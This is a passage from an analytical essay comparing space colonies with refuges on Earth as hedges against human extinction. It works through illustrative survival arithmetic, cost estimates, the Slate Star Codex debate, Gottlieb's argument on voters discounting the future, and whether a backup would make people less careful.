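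Different refuges on Earth suit different catastrophes. New Zealand has good prospects in a nuclear winter, a submarine in heavy fallout, and a sealed shelter in a pandemic. If three refuges each survived 30 percent of catastrophes, and their weaknesses were unrelated, at least one would survive in about 66 percent of catastrophes. Real refuges would share some weaknesses, so the true figure would be lower, but building three different kinds would still be better than building three copies of one.

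### A debate that ended with both sides conceding

Nick D and Rob S (2019) wrote *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* for a contest on the blog Slate Star Codex in which people who disagreed wrote essays together. They agreed that humanity should build closed "lifeboats" but disagreed about where to put them.

The argument for space colonies was that they would be more isolated and might also be useful for research. The argument for refuges on Earth was that they would be cheaper and safer to develop, since outsiders could evacuate the occupants if something went wrong, or deliver oxygen as they did at Biosphere 2.

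Nick D and Rob S compared the cost of housing 4,000 families, or 16,000 people, on Earth and on Mars. For Earth, they used the price of an office building with 6.5 million square feet of floor space, about $1 billion or $250,000 per family. For Mars, they scaled down Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a city of a million people, which gave $1.6–160 billion for transport alone.

Both estimates are too low. An office building doesn't recycle its air or grow food. Biosphere 2 did both, and cost roughly $150 million for eight people. At that rate, 16,000 places would cost $300 billion. But Biosphere 2 also contained a rainforest and an ocean, which a refuge could do without, so the right figure for Earth is probably between the office-building estimate and $300 billion. Scaling down the Martian city is a worse mistake, because 16,000 colonists would need nearly as many kinds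 of mine, factory and workshop as a million, and so would probably still depend on Earth.

By the end, the advocate of space colonies had accepted that people should build lifeboats on Earth first. The advocate of Earth then conceded that a colony would be much harder to abandon. A government could easily close a lifeboat on Earth when it lost interest, but bringing thousands of colonists home would cost billions of dollars and need the support of several successive parliaments.

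This is a good argument about politics, but it doesn't settle the whole debate. A government that can't afford to bring colonists home can still stop sending supplies, which would kill them if the colony isn't yet self-sufficient. An endowment or a treaty could protect a refuge on Earth from budget cuts for much less money.

A commenter, John Schilling, gave a better reason to prefer Mars. The long journey quarantines every visitor, whereas a refuge on Earth would need a quarantine policy. He doubted that a refuge would work if people came and went freely until it was sealed. Another commenter worried about desperate crowds outside. Rules and a remote location can reduce much of the risk, but the occupants would have to follow the rules through decades without an emergency.

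### How the completion date changes the answer

A hedge does nothing about disasters that happen before it is ready. Let h be the yearly chance of an event that would kill everyone if there were no hedge, and let S(t) be the chance that no such event has happened by year t. If h is constant,

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

If h changes, S(t) is the product of the yearly survival chances. Suppose a colony is ready in year T and survives a share s of these events. Over 200 years it reduces the chance of extinction by

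s × [S(T) − S(200)]

The bracket is the chance that the first such event comes after the colony is ready but before year 200.

All the inputs that follow are illustrative. Let the colony be ready in year 100 and survive 30 percent of events, a single number standing in for a judgement about each threat. With a steady danger of 0.2 percent a year, S(100) is 0.819 and S(200) is 0.670, so the reduction is

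0.3 × (0.819 − 0.670) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. Now suppose that the danger is brief, at 0.5 percent a year for 30 years and 0.02 percent afterwards. S(100) is then 0.848 and S(200) is 0.832, and the colony removes only about 0.5 points. Most of the danger has passed before it is ready. Finishing in year 50 would raise this only to about 0.8 points.

The next table adds a refuge that is ready in year 10, and a prevention programme that cuts the yearly danger by a tenth from year 10 onwards:

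| | Steady danger | Brief danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction in 200 years with no measure | 33.0% | 16.8% |
| **Reduction in percentage points from:** | | |
| Colony in year 100, surviving 30% of events | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Refuge in year 10, surviving 30% | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| Refuge in year 10, surviving 10% | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Refuge in year 10, surviving 30%, but closed in year 60 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Prevention that cuts the yearly danger by a tenth | 2.6 | 1.1 |

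The refuge has to survive only about 14 percent of events to match the colony if the danger is steady, and about 4 percent if it is brief. The upper end of Turchin and Green's guess for submarines, 10 percent, falls between these figures. A refuge that governments later abandon keeps most of its value if the danger is brief but loses most of it if the danger is steady. The worry about abandonment that ended the Slate Star Codex debate therefore matters mainly to people who expect the danger to last.

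Cost adds to the refuge's advantage. Turchin and Green think that even the first space refuges would probably cost more than $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the colony would cost about $220 billion per percentage point if the danger is steady and $2 trillion if it is brief. A $100 billion refuge that survived only 10 percent of events would cost about $32 billion per point in the first case and $84 billion in the second. These figures leave out running costs, which could be large for either project over 200 years.

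The formula assumes that survivors face no second catastrophe before year 200. If they faced the same yearly danger and always had a colony in reserve, the reduction in the steady-danger case would be 4.2 points instead of 4.5.

Both dangers in the example are also higher than many experts expect. They imply an 18 or 15 percent chance of extinction within a century, close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for existential catastrophe. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate was 6 percent. A steady danger of that size would reduce the colony's benefit to about 1.7 points and the 30 percent refuge's to 3.3.

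Some evidence suggests that dangers change over time. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* estimates that a civilisation that keeps nuclear weapons on high alert faces a yearly hazard of roughly 0.1 to 1 percent. This estimate is for the survival of civilisation, so the chance of extinction would be lower. The paper finds that the danger seems to have fallen substantially since the Cold War, though too few years have passed to be sure.

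### Thorstad and the time of perils

Thorstad, the critic of Aschenbrenner's growth model, doubts that humanity is in a brief time of perils after which it will be safe. He finds the usual reasons for expecting safety, such as economic growth and greater wisdom, unconvincing. If he is right, the steady case is closer to the truth, and a colony established a century from now would still have plenty of risk to protect against.

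But the same doubts reduce the value of surviving. Suppose every century carries the same risk r and each century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

If people cut the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, they gain f × v, where v is the value of one century, whatever the risk r is. Even removing all of this century's risk gains no more than v, because later centuries remain just as dangerous. Claims that prevention has astronomical value therefore usually depend on the assumption that the danger will soon fall to a very low level. A colony or refuge that lasts has an advantage over such prevention because it also lowers the risk in later centuries.

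The two cases can be compared by asking how long humanity would last after year 200. On average it would survive another 500 years with a steady danger of 0.2 percent, and another 5,000 years at 0.02 percent. Multiplying these by the reductions in the table gives the expected years gained, ignoring any protection after year 200:

| | Steady danger | Brief danger |
|---|---|---|
| Colony in year 100 | 22 years | 25 years |
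| Refuge in year 10, surviving 30% | 47 years | 179 years |

The colony is worth about the same in both cases, because if the danger is brief, the colony reduces it less but protects a longer future. The early refuge is worth more than the colony in both cases, and its advantage is much greater if the danger is brief. A funder can therefore prefer the refuge without settling whether Thorstad is right, as long as the refuge can survive about the same share of disasters as the colony.

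No colony is likely to be self-sufficient within 30 years. Some people expect the danger to fall because humanity will settle other worlds, but that reason can't justify the brief case, in which the danger falls after 30 years.

### Money that would not go to prevention

Much of the money for space is not available for other purposes, although all of it has been treated as available in the comparison so far. If Musk gave up his plan to build a city on Mars, there is no reason to think he would spend the money on submarines for survivors or on respirators. The protection from his colony would therefore cost other funders almost nothing.

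That is a reason to welcome the colony, but a weak reason to donate to it. A $10 million donation would barely speed up a project that costs hundreds of billions. The same money would cover Walker and colleagues' first purchase of reusable respirators. Prevention can be even cheaper. Gottlieb (2022), in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, cites an annual budget of $1.4 million for the international body responsible for the ban on biological weapons. One converted submarine would cost as much as about 700 years of that budget.

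Space development also produces useful by-products. Rockets launch satellites that monitor crops and fires, and research on recycling air and food would help people design refuges on Earth. Baum and colleagues suggest cutting the cost of space refuges by adding them to missions that governments or companies already want for scientific, political or commercial reasons.

Gottlieb doubts that such missions will grow into a colony. Mining helium on the Moon for fusion reactors, for example, would need at most a small outpost, and the owners would have no commercial reason to spend their profits on a city that could survive without Earth. His objection seems right for most space businesses, but it applies less to SpaceX, because Musk's pay depends partly on a colony of a million people, though the colony doesn't have to be self-sufficient.

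### Public neglect of distant benefits

Gottlieb mainly argues that democracies are unlikely to pay for a colony because voters discount benefits to later generations. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, well-being a century from now counts for 0.76 percent as much as it would today. A benefit ten years away counts for 61 percent, so the problem is far less serious for a refuge that is ready in ten years.

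The evidence shows that people value future lives less than present ones, but it doesn't establish how much less. In a 1992 telephone survey by Cropper, Aydede and Portney, people treated one life saved today as equal to about 45 saved in 100 years. Frederick later asked people to state the equivalent number of lives rather than choose between two programmes, and found a ratio of only about 3 to 1.

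Gottlieb adds that countries and generations leave the responsibility to others. The United States would pay the full cost of a colony it built, but it has less than 5 percent of the world's people and an even smaller share of everyone who might ever benefit. The Apollo programme is not a reassuring precedent, because rivalry with the Soviet Union drove it. In one survey in 1972, the year the programme ended, more than 60 percent of Americans thought the country was spending too much on space.

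Gottlieb considers it wrong to value people less merely because they live later. His argument is therefore about what voters will do, and it doesn't show that a colony is a bad investment. He also warns that a society might overcome its reluctance by rushing to build a colony when a disaster is already approaching, or that a dictatorship might build one to preserve its own rule. His remedies include citizens' assemblies whose sole task is to represent future generations.

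Newer surveys suggest that the neglect isn't simply due to ignorance of the danger. Coleman and colleagues found that most Americans they asked considered extinction bad, and 92 percent thought people could do something to reduce the risk. The median American estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5 percent. But when people ranked eight issues, they put preventing extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In an experiment with 1,000 people, the researchers persuaded participants that a lower probability of extinction was enough to make preventing it the top priority, but this did not change how participants ranked it against other issues.

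Clean air in schools prevents ordinary infections each winter, and a stock of food helps after an earthquake. A sealed refuge or a Martian city offers much less to people who never need it. A protective measure that also improves healthcare should therefore be easier to fund year after year. Baum (2015) likewise looks for ways to motivate people who care only about the near future.

### Whether a backup makes people careless

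People who believe that humanity has a backup may do less to protect Earth. This concern applies most to powerful people, because a billionaire or head of government with a place in a refuge has a little less to lose from a pandemic or a war. During the Cold War, critics of civil defence feared that shelters would make leaders more willing to risk nuclear war.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a space colony or a refuge against extinction would make people take more risks, and evidence from other protections is mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had saved no lives overall because drivers in safer cars took more risks. But a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws by Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more dangerously.

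A closer comparison is spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which many people fear would become an excuse not to cut emissions. In a German experiment by Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, published in 2016, people who were told about this technique bought more carbon offsets than people who were not, perhaps because the idea alarmed them. The experiment measured small purchases by ordinary people, so it is weak evidence of how a government would behave.

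A very small drop in caution would cancel the benefit of a colony that arrives late. In the brief-danger example, if the promise of a colony makes people less careful during the first 30 years and the yearly danger rises by 4 percent, from 0.5 to 0.52 percent, the colony no longer reduces the total risk. For the refuge that is ready in year 10 and survives 30 percent of events, the danger would have to rise by about 36 percent to cancel the benefit. No experiment could rule out a 4 percent change in how carefully governments handle viruses or nuclear weapons.

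A colony cannot serve as humanity's backup while it still depends on Earth. Describing it as one long before it can survive alone exaggerates its value and could encourage people to take risks for which no backup exists.
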